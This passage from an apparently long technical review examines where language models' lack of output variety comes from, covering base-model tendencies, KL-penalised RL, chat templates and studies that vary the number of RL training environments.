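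Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics they planned to test. The model still favoured one image for each of four topics. Next, they added one example per topic. When the example used the image the model already favoured, that image's frequency rose to between 48% and 92% across topics. When the example compared time to a sandwich, the model never used the sandwich and continued to favour the river.

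They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their further test supports a narrower conclusion, because the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times in the training data. Reinforcement learning can reward the same habit far more often, so these results don't rule out that post-training can create a new default. The results do suggest that a habit takes much less training to produce when it fits the base model's existing tendencies.

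The evidence that this convergence originates in the base model has other limits. The main fine-tuning experiments used one model and five topics. The researchers normally excluded the least likely words when sampling, and without this restriction the average share of the favourite image fell from 39% to 30%. In a preliminary analysis, an image's frequency in the training text also could not by itself predict which answers would converge. This counts against the simplest web-data explanation, but more complicated patterns in the same data could still explain the convergence.

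*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that language models' outputs can be less or more varied than the text they are supposed to match, depending on the model and dataset. The likelihood objective is therefore unlikely to be a universal cause of sameness. It is better understood as setting the initial probabilities of different outputs, which later training can sharpen or change.

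### Where environment diversity enters

The result for a particular default depends on both those starting odds and the graders' preferences. For two equally useful designs under a KL penalty, the optimum can be written as a sum:

ln(final odds) = ln(reference odds) + d ÷ β

Here d is the average difference between the graders' rewards for the two designs, including any typicality bias. If the reference model makes three cream pages for every white one, and graders give cream an extra 0.1, the final odds at β = 0.05 are about 22 to 1 in favor of cream. The reference model accounts for a factor of 3 and the graders for a factor of 7.4.

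Because the number of environments does not appear in this formula, adding environments during RL can help only if it changes the net preference, d. Whether it does depends on how the new graders' preferences relate to those of the old graders.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model has one habit for background colour that it uses on every page, and each environment has its own grader. Some graders score cream higher and others score white higher, with no overall lean towards either colour. The difference in score has a standard deviation of 0.1 across graders. If the differences are independent and the K environments count equally, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1 ÷ √K. If every grader instead gives cream an extra 0.1, the average difference is 0.1 however many environments there are. The table compares the two cases at β = 0.05.

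| Number of environments | Typical net preference, independent tastes | Odds multiplied by | Net preference, shared taste | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 7.4 | 0.10 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 2.7 | 0.10 | 7.4 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 7.4 |

Using a hundred environments nearly cancels the graders' influence on the default if their tastes are independent, but doesn't reduce it if they all have the same taste. Real graders probably fall somewhere in between. If a quarter of the variance in their preferences comes from a shared taste, the typical net preference levels off near 0.05, however many environments the developer adds.

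Typicality bias is probably shared in this way because it comes from general features of human judgement. Using one language model to grade many tasks would have a similar effect. The Nerdy reward's bias toward creature words was also shared in this way.

A weaker penalty also increases the number of environments a developer would need, because smaller preferences left over after averaging can then decide the outcome. To keep the typical effect on the odds below a factor of two, this illustration would need nine independent graders at β = 0.05, just over 50 at β = 0.02 and more than 20,000 at β = 0.001.

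The assumption of a single habit for every page matters because a model that can distinguish the tasks may learn to make cream pages for a café whose grader likes cream and blue pages for a bank whose grader likes blue. This is the most promising way for varied environments to make outputs less alike, because it rewards the model for responding to the business. But it would only make outputs for different prompts less alike, without adding variety among outputs for the same prompt. The model's behavior for a business outside its training would depend on how far each habit spreads. Zhao and colleagues' goblin experiment suggests that this varies greatly with the conditions under which the model learned the habit.

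If this argument is right, adding environments with independent graders should weaken a model's fixed defaults on unrelated requests, provided the starting model, the penalty and the amount of training stay the same. Adding the same tasks under one shared grader should weaken those defaults much less. Neither change should do much to reduce repetition among answers to a single prompt. An experiment that added tasks but kept one grader could therefore show no benefit, even if varied grading would have helped.

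A collapse can also happen in a very broad mix whose graders don't reward any particular style. For example, the mix might cover a hundred kinds of business, each with its own grader that checks only whether the page works. If the model starts with the roaster's probabilities in every case, RL without a penalty will move all hundred towards the centred page. A penalty would limit that movement, but even at the optimum the centred page would remain the more common choice for every business, in the same ratio of five to three.

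## Comparisons of models trained on different data

The rival explanations for sameness imply that a model's outputs should narrow at different stages of training. Testing them requires copies of one model from each stage, which companies seldom release. The Allen Institute for AI released such copies for Olmo 3, a family of open models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 of them, each with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The biggest losses of variety came from training models to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model removed little variety, even when its tasks came from a single subject.

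### One base model, three lines of training

All 13 copies started from the same base model. The developers trained the Think models to write out their reasoning before answering, using about 2.3 million examples whose reasoning and answers came from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly and were trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning (RL). For a third line, RL-Zero, the developers applied RL directly to the base model.

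Karouzos and colleagues gave each model 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and contested questions. They collected 16 answers to every prompt, removed any written-out reasoning, and measured the average embedding distance between the answers. This shows how similar a model's answers to the same prompt are, but not whether it has habits that recur across prompts. The table shows how much each training stage changed the average distance, as a percentage of the base model's average.

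| Stage | Think line | Instruct line |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| RL | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early loss of variety in the Think line to its two related teachers. Even millions of their answers cover a small part of what a model could say, and a model trained to imitate them reproduces that part. The broader examples in the Instruct line preserved more variety at first, but DPO then removed most of the advantage. Both lines ended with an effective number of about 1.8 distinct answers out of 16, compared with 3.4 for the base model. They conclude that the data affect when and how sharply variety falls, but perhaps not its final level.

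The results for individual tasks further weaken the case for broader examples. Four of the tasks resemble the requests behind most complaints about sameness: stories, contested questions, everyday instructions and difficult requests from real users. On these four, supervised fine-tuning removed an average of 60% of the base model's variety in the Think line and 56% in the Instruct line. On the other eleven tasks, the losses were 63% and 31%. On the real users' requests, the broader examples led to a larger loss, 61% against 52%. Most of their benefit was in summaries, mathematics and questions about code.

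DPO had less effect on the Think line, probably because there was little variety left to remove. The institute's report, *Olmo 3* (2025), suggests a second reason for the large drop in the Instruct line. In many of the preference pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Training on such pairs pushes a model towards one teacher's answers, much as the Think examples pushed it towards those of two teachers. This explanation is a guess, since the developers also used other kinds of pairs and did not measure variety.

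The developers also relied on their own taste, choosing between candidate versions partly through an informal look at the answers, which the report calls a "vibe test". This test could favour a familiar style even if no grader did.

### Better stories, and fewer of them

The finished Think and Instruct models' stories were judged better than the base model's but were less varied. For 16 stories on the same prompt, the effective number of different stories was 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for the finished models. A language model judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The lost variety affects readers who ask for several stories, but a reader who wants only one is much better off with a finished model.

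In the Think line's stories, a measure of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished model, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model therefore tells similar stories in varied language. The base model's low score for wording suggests that its drafts repeat a lot of text, so some of the variety that training removed was probably rambling.

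Some of the loss of variety on other tasks also comes from removing mistakes, as in Shypula and colleagues' comparison of usable programs. Karouzos and colleagues excluded this effect by measuring variety among correct answers only. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained. The share was 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% for instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model got about 8.5 of its 16 attempts right, with an effective number of 1.7 among the correct ones. After training, the Think model got about 15 right, but the effective number fell to 1.3.

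### What changed along with the data

The Instruct line started from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning, rather than from the base model. Its developers chose this starting point because it raised the average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8, according to *Olmo 3*. The 38% loss is therefore what remained after broader examples had partly reversed an earlier collapse. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that these examples recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. This suggests that better data can help widen a narrowed model, but it does not show what the same examples would have done to the base model.

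The two lines differ in more than the number of teachers. The Think examples contain long reasoning and the Instruct examples do not. The Instruct prompts come from 22 datasets, including real conversations, safety tests, logic puzzles and calls to software tools. Any of these differences could have helped to preserve variety. The number of teachers is also unclear. Karouzos and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 as sources of the answers, but the developers report replacing answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1. A cleaner test would use the same prompts and starting model for both lines and vary only the number of teachers.

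### Variety that depends on the prompt

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models' outputs lost variety because writing out reasoning leads a model to the same answer each time. They gave the models an empty reasoning section, so that the models answered immediately. They report that variety did not return, and attribute the collapse to what the models had learned rather than to the way they answered.

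That is true for most of the tasks, but the appendix contains an exception. When the final Think model summarised Reddit posts without reasoning first, the average distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse, beating the reference summaries in only 12.5% of comparisons, down from 38.2%. Much of the new variety may therefore consist of poor summaries.

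The format around a request can have a larger effect. Chat models normally receive a request inside a template, with markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five small chat models the same requests from nine tasks, with and without this template. The answers were more varied without it in 41 of the 45 comparisons. They also asked for a random news item 1,024 times, and nearly all the items were about science with the template, while those written without it also covered sport, health and politics.

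The exact markers mattered less than the signal that a conversation was under way. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones restored only a little variety. The plain words "user" and "assistant" restored more, but the answers were still less varied than with the bare request. The template had a similar effect to the words "Sure! Happy to help." in Fortier and colleagues' experiment.

In a test with a Llama model, asking it to be creative within the template raised the average distance among stories from 0.329 to 0.343, while removing the template instead raised it to 0.477.

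Yun and colleagues then fine-tuned a small Llama model several times on one broad collection of examples, changing only the format each time. The distances below are for stories the resulting models wrote.

| Format | Average distance among stories |
|---|---|
| Chat template | 0.425 |
| Several chat templates in rotation | 0.430 |
| Chat template, with plain text making up a third of the training data | 0.434 |
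| No template in training or in use | 0.526 |

Variety rose by nearly a quarter without any new tasks. Rotating the templates barely increased variety, and Yun and colleagues suggest this is because the templates all share the structure of a conversation. Rotating training environments could have equally little effect if they look different but share an underlying structure. The result was less clear outside stories, since rotating the templates did broaden the topics of news items and travel recommendations.

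Worse answers do not fully explain the extra variety. The model trained without a template did better on general requests than the one trained with it, and solved 43.6% of a set of school mathematics problems compared with 39.4%. It did worse at programming, scoring 12.8% against 16.5%. Removing the template from a model that had trained with it did more harm, cutting the mathematics score to 23.9%.

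Chat templates complicate comparisons between base models and chat models because usually only the chat models receive one. Some of the loss in the Olmo study may therefore come from the format and not from the example answers. RL-Zero wasn't trained as a chat assistant, so a template would influence it less.

### Reinforcement learning without the examples

The RL-Zero models kept an average of 93% of the base model's variety, which made them the most varied models in the study after the base model. Most of them were trained in one narrow field, such as mathematics or programming, with no penalty for drifting from the base model. If narrow RL environments were enough to make outputs generic, these models would have been expected to be among the most repetitive.

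The developers also trained one RL-Zero model on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction following and chat. Comparing it with the model trained only on mathematics is the study's closest thing to a direct test of environment diversity. Karouzos and colleagues report averages for only some of these models, but the others can be calculated from their table of results for each task. The last two columns below show how often a language-model judge preferred each model's answers to the base model's.

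| RL training | Variety kept, all tasks | Variety kept, everyday requests | Wins, everyday requests | Wins, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95% | 97% | 53.1% | 49.9% |
| Programming | 88% | 56% | 55.4% | 54.6% |
| Instruction following | 99% | 55% | 32.8% | 52.4% |
| Mixture | 87% | 49% | 76.7% | 53.6% |

Contrary to the claim, the model trained only on mathematics gave more varied answers than the one trained on the mixture in 14 of the 15 tasks. The gap was largest on everyday requests, where training on the mixture halved the average distance between answers but made them much better. Without that task, the overall gap would narrow from about eight percentage points to between five and six. The effective number of answers to everyday requests fell only from 2.2 to 2.0, so the halving may exaggerate the difference a reader would notice.

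The gap on everyday requests may be due more to the subject matter of the training data than to its breadth. The mixture included chat, so it trained the model on requests much like those in the test. Training on mathematics alone would have done little to change how the model answers such requests, which would explain why its answers outside mathematics stayed varied.

The difference could also be an accident of particular training runs. The developers later trained a second programming model for longer. On the eight tasks that involve summaries, instructions, stories, contested questions and real users' requests, the first programming model kept 85% of the base model's variety and the second kept 94%. The mathematics model kept 94% and the model trained on the mixture kept 83%. The two programming models therefore differed by 9 percentage points, almost as much as the 11 points between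 the narrow mathematics model and the broad mixture model.

The averages can also depend heavily on one task. Karouzos and colleagues report that the model trained on instruction following kept an average of 99% of the base model's variety, and they suggest that more specific rewards cause larger losses. But on one set of questions about code, that model's answers were more than twice as varied as the base model's. Without those questions, its average falls to about 93%, slightly below the mathematics model's 95%.

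A more basic objection is that RL-Zero may have stayed varied because it learned so little. RL on mathematics raised its share of correct first attempts at the school problems from 56% to 61%, while the Think model reached 93%. Its algebra score barely changed. Its stories were about as good as the base model's and much worse than those of the finished models.

The second programming model is the clearest case in which direct RL taught a model a lot. It succeeded in 67% of its attempts at one set of programming problems, compared with 18% for the base model. The average distance between correct programs fell from 0.168 to 0.124, almost the same as the Think model's 0.126, though the programs' structure remained about as varied. The comparison is imperfect because it includes only problems that a model solved at least twice, and the base model did so for fewer problems. Still, it suggests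 that RL can narrow a model once it substantially improves performance.

Low quality doesn't fully explain the differences in variety, however. On the algebra problems, RL-Zero trained on mathematics and the Think model without its reasoning both got about 49% of their attempts right, but RL-Zero's correct answers were about twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised RL-Zero's score by 15 percentage points and the Think model's by seven. Since their accuracy was about the same, the difference probably comes from their training, although the Think model had not been trained to answer without reasoning.

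These results show that a model can go through RL in a single field without becoming generic elsewhere, and that imitating a few teachers can do much more damage. They don't show that narrow environments are harmless. People complain about sameness in finished assistants, which have usually had both kinds of training.

### When RL settles on one style

RL sharply narrows outputs in some experiments. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what was in the training data. The data included mathematical text and three collections of solved problems, two in different styles of computer code and one in ordinary prose. Each style had recognisable features, so the researchers could count how often a model used it.

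They then applied RL to school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. A model with 150 million parameters began with a mixture of all three styles. Despite the variety in its original training data, nearly all its answers were in the first style of code before it had gone through the problems once. Its first attempts became more accurate, but the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts fell slightly by the end.

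A style that the model used less often at the start could become dominant. In one run, the model initially wrote 62% of its answers in the second style of code and 28% in the first, but it switched almost entirely to the first, which was more often correct. This fits the mathematics of RL, in which a rarer answer can overtake a common one if it earns more reward.

When the training data contained twice as much of the second style, the model instead switched to that style and its accuracy fell, even though its initial mixture of answers was much the same. A larger model, with a billion parameters and the same training data as the first, settled on prose, which was its least common style at the start and not its most accurate. *Echo Chamber* links this preference to the larger model's greater ability to solve problems in prose. The choice of style may therefore depend both on what a model already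 does and on what it can learn to do well.

RL also made the model more consistent in details that didn't affect the answer. In a run where the original data contained only the first style, the model initially varied between two kinds of quotation mark around the note at the top of each program, but by the end it consistently used one. The reward depended only on the final number, so this choice of quotation mark was a default in the same sense as a lighthouse or an indigo button.

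The models still learned skills that carried over to unfamiliar problems, although similar training made models' solutions more alike. After RL on the school problems alone, one of the billion-parameter models improved from 33.4% to 43.6% on a harder set.

*Echo Chamber* and the Olmo study measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. *Echo Chamber* counts styles on the kind of problem used in training, and its models were tiny and trained mostly on mathematics. The Olmo study measures differences in meaning across many kinds of task. Someone reading the solutions would easily notice a switch from prose to code, but RL-Zero could change its style on mathematics problems without much effect on its stories.

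### How a narrower range spreads

Narrow training environments can make a model's outputs generic only if the habits it learns spread beyond the tasks that produced them. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that a loss of variety can spread from one mathematics question to another. For two models and two sets of questions, they counted how many different final answers each question received during RL, and compared this with the count in the same number of answers from the model before RL.

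On questions the model had not yet solved, it tried fewer different answers after RL than before. Training on those questions alone would not have caused this, because when every attempt at a question fails, all the attempts earn the same reward and none is reinforced over the others. Song and colleagues conclude that as the model concentrated on the right answers to solved questions, its answers to the unsolved ones narrowed as well.

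A better model should make fewer careless mistakes, so fewer wrong answers are not necessarily a loss. But although RL solved training questions faster at first, it ended up solving fewer of them than the original model did with the same number of attempts. This suggests that some of the answers it stopped trying would have been correct. The drift penalty is unlikely to have caused this narrowing, because it pulls a model back towards its original range of answers.

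All these questions were mathematical, so the effect could be limited to closely related tasks. The RL-Zero results suggest that it is, because training on mathematics hardly changed the variety of the model's stories. How far a loss of variety spreads to other tasks may depend on how similar they are to the training tasks and on how much training changes the model.

### From a default to a fixed view

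A preference can spread to new subjects more readily if training rewards it in many different situations. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied this with questions about everyday decisions that have two reasonable answers. Each answer reflects one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. One question might ask whether to accept a distant job or stay near relatives. The researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side of six such values.

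The researchers call the result default collapse, meaning that the model nearly always takes the same point of view when a prompt doesn't specify one. With supervised fine-tuning, this happened early in the first pass through the data. DPO and RL from human preferences also produced it. It occurred whichever side the researchers chose, even if the original model had leaned the other way.

The questions covered seven areas of life, and the researchers kept two of them, work and family, out of the training. The models' preference was about as strong in those two areas as in the other five. It also appeared when the models answered in their own words, although the training used only multiple-choice questions. This result is closer to the claim's final step than the mathematics result is, because the preference spread to new topics and to a new kind of answer.

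The preference still spread in these models, although their training questions came from five areas of life. The preferred answers all leaned the same way, as they would in environments that share one grader's taste. The experiment did not compare training on five areas with training on one, so it can't show whether the wider range of questions made the preference spread further.

A strong default is a smaller problem if users can change it. Dierking and colleagues measured this "in-context steerability" by telling each model which view to adopt. A model counted as steerable on a question only if it could follow instructions to take either side. The original models were highly steerable, but as training went on, they increasingly gave the trained answer regardless of the instruction. Free-form answers also became less steerable, but later. For a while, some models could still argue for a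 view that they no longer chose in a multiple-choice question.

In most failures, the model could no longer recognise which answer expressed the view it had to adopt. Failures in which it recognised the right answer but did not give it were much less common. The researchers then took Llama models with almost no steerability left and trained them briefly to match answers to views. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90% on new questions, and the models mostly kept their trained defaults.

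A model can therefore have a strong default and still be able to do something else. For example, two models might both make cream pages when the prompt doesn't specify a colour, but only one might be able to make a good blue page on request. The repair experiment is less conclusive about why steerability disappears. Its matching questions were worded similarly to the steering instructions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice on a closely related task.

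## Experiments that vary the number of training environments

Researchers have to train the same model on smaller and larger sets of environments, with everything else held constant, to find out what more varied training adds. Several groups have done this since late 2025, mostly with small open models. They found that success on unfamiliar tasks usually rises with the number of environments, but they did not measure whether the models' outputs became less alike.

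### From one puzzle to 256

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 small environments written by hand, with tasks such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku and finding an integral. In each environment, one program generates new problems and another checks the answers. The problems start easy, and harder ones appear once the model solves at least 90% of those at the highest difficulty it has reached.

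Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments at random and took 50 problems from each as a test. They made four training sets from the rest, each containing all the smaller ones. The smallest had only multiplication. The set of four added division, sorting and the game of Euclid, the set of 16 added tasks such as finding the shortest path through a network, and the largest had 256 environments. They trained four models on each set, using the same method. One was a base model with seven billion parameters, and the other three had 1.5 billion and had already learned to write out their reasoning.

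Every model solved more of the test problems after training on a larger set of environments. Zeng and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't list them. A larger supply of practice problems can't explain the improvement, since the multiplication environment alone can produce any number of them.

Part of the reason, though, could be that the larger training sets resemble the test more closely. All 400 environments come from one team, and the random split put similar problems in both the training and test sets. The test includes a skyscraper puzzle, a stone game and a problem about sorting with two stacks, and the largest training set includes different versions of the first two and a problem about sorting with one stack. A model trained on 256 environments has probably practised problems similar to many in the test, while a model trained only on multiplication has practised few. The experiment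 also used only one training set of each size, so the result for "one environment" is specifically a result for multiplication.

Results on benchmarks outside the training environments suggest that the benefit extends beyond familiar tasks. Zeng and colleagues took a model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, code and logic rose by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. Continuing to train it on its original data instead added 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours.

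This comparison changes more than the number of environments. The original data was not narrow, since it had about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, logic, science and following instructions. The new environments also adjusted their difficulty to the model, which helps even when the number of environments stays the same. When Zeng and colleagues trained on the same 256 environments with a fixed range of difficulty, the models did worse than with adjusted difficulty.

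### The same number of problems, but more kinds

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of a base model, Qwen3-8B, each trained on 20,000 problems. The first copy's problems all came from one environment, where the task is to write a program that fits some example inputs and outputs. The second copy got 5,000 of those problems and 5,000 from each of three other environments. In those, the model had to predict what a program returns, find an input that produces a given result, or find an input that makes a program fail a test. A larger model wrote the problems for all four environments.

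The copy trained in four environments did better on two sets of mathematics problems, although neither copy's training environments included mathematics. On a coding benchmark, its first attempts were slightly less likely to succeed, but it was more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts.

Adding more problems of the same kind did not have these effects. When Sancaktar and colleagues raised the number of real programming-contest problems from 25,000 to 81,000, the model's scores still levelled off early. When they added 20,000 program-writing problems to the 25,000 real ones, Qwen3-8B's coding scores improved, but its mathematics scores stayed about the same or fell slightly. These results support the claim that varied environments make a model more capable, at least in the related subjects of coding and mathematics.

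They also compared 25,000 real problems with 20,000 synthetic ones spread across the four environments. A Llama model trained on the synthetic problems did better in mathematics and solved more of the coding problems within ten attempts. This is weaker evidence about the effect of variety, because the source of the problems changed along with the number of environments.

The results for one and ten attempts are the closest these experiments come to evidence of more varied outputs. They show the same reversal as the results for the agents trained on AppWorld and Terminal-Bench, and extra attempts again help more after broader training. But the copy trained on four environments may be trying several approaches to a problem, or it may be making random errors in a single approach, in which case its programs could all look the same.

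Another, simpler explanation for the wider gap is that the copy trained on four environments had only a quarter as much practice at writing programs, which the coding benchmark tests. RL tends to make a model more consistent at whatever it practises. A run on 5,000 program-writing problems alone would help show whether the other three environments widened the copy's range of attempts.

### Ten tasks against three

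Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from a much weaker result in *Forge*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on up to ten optimisation problems, such as planning the shortest route through a list of cities or packing the most valuable items into a knapsack. The reward was higher the closer a solution came to one from a conventional program. They kept the total amount of training data the same, so a model trained on three tasks saw about 3.3 times as many examples of each as a model trained on ten. The table shows scores on five tests unrelated to route planning or knapsacks.

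| Training tasks | Logic | Mathematics | Olympiad problems | Science | Following instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9 | 72.4 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 73.5 | 50.4 |
| 3 | 43.8 | 74.8 | 30.5 | 37.4 | 78.5 | 53.0 |
| 5 | 44.2 | 73.2 | 31.9 | 37.4 | 78.0 | 52.9 |
| 7 | 44.2 | 76.2 | 30.4 | 35.9 | 78.8 | 53.1 |
| 10 | 44.1 | 74.6 | 32.1 | 37.4 | 79.6 | 53.6 |

*Forge* concludes from these figures that "task diversity drives generalization more than data quantity". But three tasks produce about four fifths of the improvement, and the other seven add 0.6 points. The average dips slightly between three tasks and five, and the mathematics score falls, rises and falls again. The paper gives no repeated runs or margins of error, so chance could easily account for the 0.6-point difference. It also describes the 3.8-point gain in mathematics with seven tasks as a gain over three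 tasks, but the table shows it is a gain over no training.

The 0.6-point difference looks even smaller beside other results in the same paper. In a separate set of runs on route planning alone, the average ranged from 51.5 to 52.9, depending on the mix and order of easy and hard problems. That 1.4-point range is more than twice the change from adding seven tasks. A model trained only on an ordinary set of mathematics problems averaged 53.9, higher than the model trained on all ten tasks.

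The training method mattered far more. Training the same model to imitate a larger model's good solutions lowered its average to 38.4, even though the solutions covered all ten tasks. The Olmo comparison also suggests that variety doesn't prevent this loss, since imitating a few teachers did more damage there than RL in a single subject.

Two studies of agents that use software tools report much larger gains than *Forge* does, probably because they test tool use, the skill that the models practised. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average success rate on four tests of tool use rises from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978, and most of the gain comes from the first 500. In *EnvFactory* (2026), models of three sizes improve as the number of environments rises from 50 to 75 and then to 85. The paper describes diminishing returns because the second increase helped less, but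 that increase added only 10 environments, while the first added 25.

### Agents that leave their training environment

Testing a model outside the only environment it trained in shows which habits it carries over. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents separately in five environments and tested each agent in the other four. The environments were an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. The larger of their two models, with seven billion parameters, gained an average of about 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.44 points in the others.

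One result was much worse than the average. After training in the grid world, BabyAI, the agent's score in the shop, WebShop, fell from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to depend on that list, so it could no longer choose valid actions reliably in WebShop. This habit from a narrow environment carried over to an unrelated one, as the last part of the claim requires, but it made the agent incompetent there rather than giving it a uniform style.

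One of their case studies comes closer to showing sameness. An agent trained in ALFWorld, the household environment, had to answer a question with the search engine. It kept repeating nearly the same search and getting the same results. An agent trained on searching also failed at first, but it made its searches more specific until it found the answer. A single example can't show how common such loops are.

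Xi and colleagues also trained agents in one environment and then another, and tested them in the remaining three. A second environment often helped. Agents trained in the shop gained between 10 and 16 points on the crafting game after training in any one of three other environments. But an agent trained on the crafting game scored 38.30 in the shop, and its score fell to 23.0 after it also trained on BabyAI. The order mattered too, since agents that trained on BabyAI and then on searching scored 15.63 points more on the crafting game than agents that trained on them in reverse. The number of environments can't explain that difference, because both groups trained on the same two. Xi and colleagues also trained on all five environments at once, which left no new environment among them for testing.

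*Paying Less Generalization Tax* reports more discouraging results. It trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four environments and tested it in the others, repeating each run three times. Training started from either a model that had received a little RL in WebShop or one that had imitated examples from three of the environments. Success in the unseen environments fell in 16 of 18 cases. Both studies include WebShop and ALFWorld, so their results for that pair can be compared. Because they score the tasks differently, only the change within each cell is meaningful.

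| Model | Trained in ALFWorld, tested in WebShop | Trained in WebShop, tested in ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 15.3 → 21.9 | 13.2 → 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 28.6 → 34.3 | 26.6 → 24.1 |
| Llama 3.1, after a little RL in WebShop | 34.4 → 15.2 | 25.8 → 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1, after imitating examples | 38.3 → 30.5 | 21.9 → 17.0 |

The Llama model had already been trained in WebShop, so its score there could fall further, but this doesn't explain the drop from 25.8 to 10.8 in ALFWorld. The model family may matter as much as the environment.

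Similarity between environments did not reliably predict how well skills transferred. SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, is much more like the ALFWorld household than like Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Yet success in SciWorld fell from 18.0% to 10.0% after training in ALFWorld and only to 13.0% after training in Sokoban. The researchers suggest that training does less harm to performance in other environments when the training environment gives the agent more to read and requires longer plans. They call this evidence indicative because it comes from only four environments.

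The paper tested part of the idea by adding irrelevant details to what the agent reads in about half of its attempts. In a household task, for example, the text might mention a monitor showing a shopping page. According to the paper's scores, this raised overall success in the unseen environments in all six comparisons, with relative increases of 6% to 33%. Nearly all the individual scores were still lower than before training. The result still matters for what counts as diversity, because the number of environments stayed the same and only the content within one of them became more varied.

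### No direct test of output variety

All these experiments measure success on new tasks. No published experiment appears to vary the number of training environments and then measure whether a model's designs, stories or phrasing become less alike. The closest is the comparison of Olmo's RL-Zero models, in which the model trained on a mixture of subjects gave less varied answers than the one trained on mathematics.

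*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) includes a suitable kind of measurement. Its researchers trained models to imitate either diverse or similar worked solutions, then gave both groups the same RL. They collected 32 answers to each of 3,822 questions from Zeng and colleagues' environments and compared the openings of the correct ones. The distance between two openings was 0 if they contained exactly the same pairs of neighbouring words and 1 if they shared none. If they shared 60 of 180 different pairs, for example, the distance would be 1 − 60 ÷ 180, or 0.67.

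Even after RL, the models that had imitated diverse solutions used more varied wording in their correct answers. The paper notes that this measure does not count distinct lines of reasoning, since two answers can describe the same steps in different words. The experiment also varied the examples the models imitated, not the environments. Still, it shows that differences in variety from the imitation stage can survive RL, which fits the Olmo results.

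The models in the other experiments may have become more repetitive as they became more capable, because their drift penalties were weak or absent. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Sancaktar and colleagues used one. *Forge* used a penalty weight of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of one too weak to preserve more than one solution.

Researchers could easily check this with Zeng and colleagues' environments, because many of the problems have several correct answers. For instance, a network can have more than one path that visits every point once, and the grader rewards all such paths equally. Researchers could count how many different paths each trained model finds. They could also ask the models trained on each of the four training sets for stories and landing pages. Because programs do all the grading in these environments, such a test would show the effect of varying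 the tasks but not the effect of using graders with different tastes.

### What counts as another environment

The word "environment" also means different things in different experiments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) proposes defining an environment as a set of rules that a computer can run, so a million multiplication problems are a million tasks in one environment. Commercial usage is looser, and Barber and Denain report that one copy of Excel may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one. The 1,978 environments in *Agent-World* are therefore not necessarily hundreds of times as varied as Sancaktar and colleagues' four.

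Developers check for variety in other ways. According to Li and colleagues' survey of environments, some filter out tasks that are too similar, and others track which tools and operations the tasks cover. Li and colleagues warn that an agent may otherwise learn surface patterns instead of general skills. Because these checks only examine the tasks, they would not reveal that a hundred environments have graders that favor the same kinds of output.

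Language models can write environments inexpensively, but they may produce hundreds of near-copies. *SPADE* (2026) measures the variety of generated environments with the Vendi Score. The score was 0.70 when the model that designed the environments could draw on a collection of source texts, and 0.04 when it couldn't. An ordinary Vendi Score can't be below 1, so these figures have presumably been divided by the batch size of 24. If so, 0.04 means that the 24 environments were no more varied than a single one, and 0.70 means that they were about as varied as 17 distinct environments. So a generator can produce variety if it has varied material to start from. Sancaktar and colleagues based their synthetic problems on snippets of real code for the same reason.

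Zeng and colleagues tried to have leading models write the environments, but the models had trouble producing clear instructions, varied problems and reliable checkers, so people wrote all 400. Once a person had designed a puzzle, though, a program could generate endless versions of it, so tasks can be partly hand-made and partly automatic.

### What a varied task is worth

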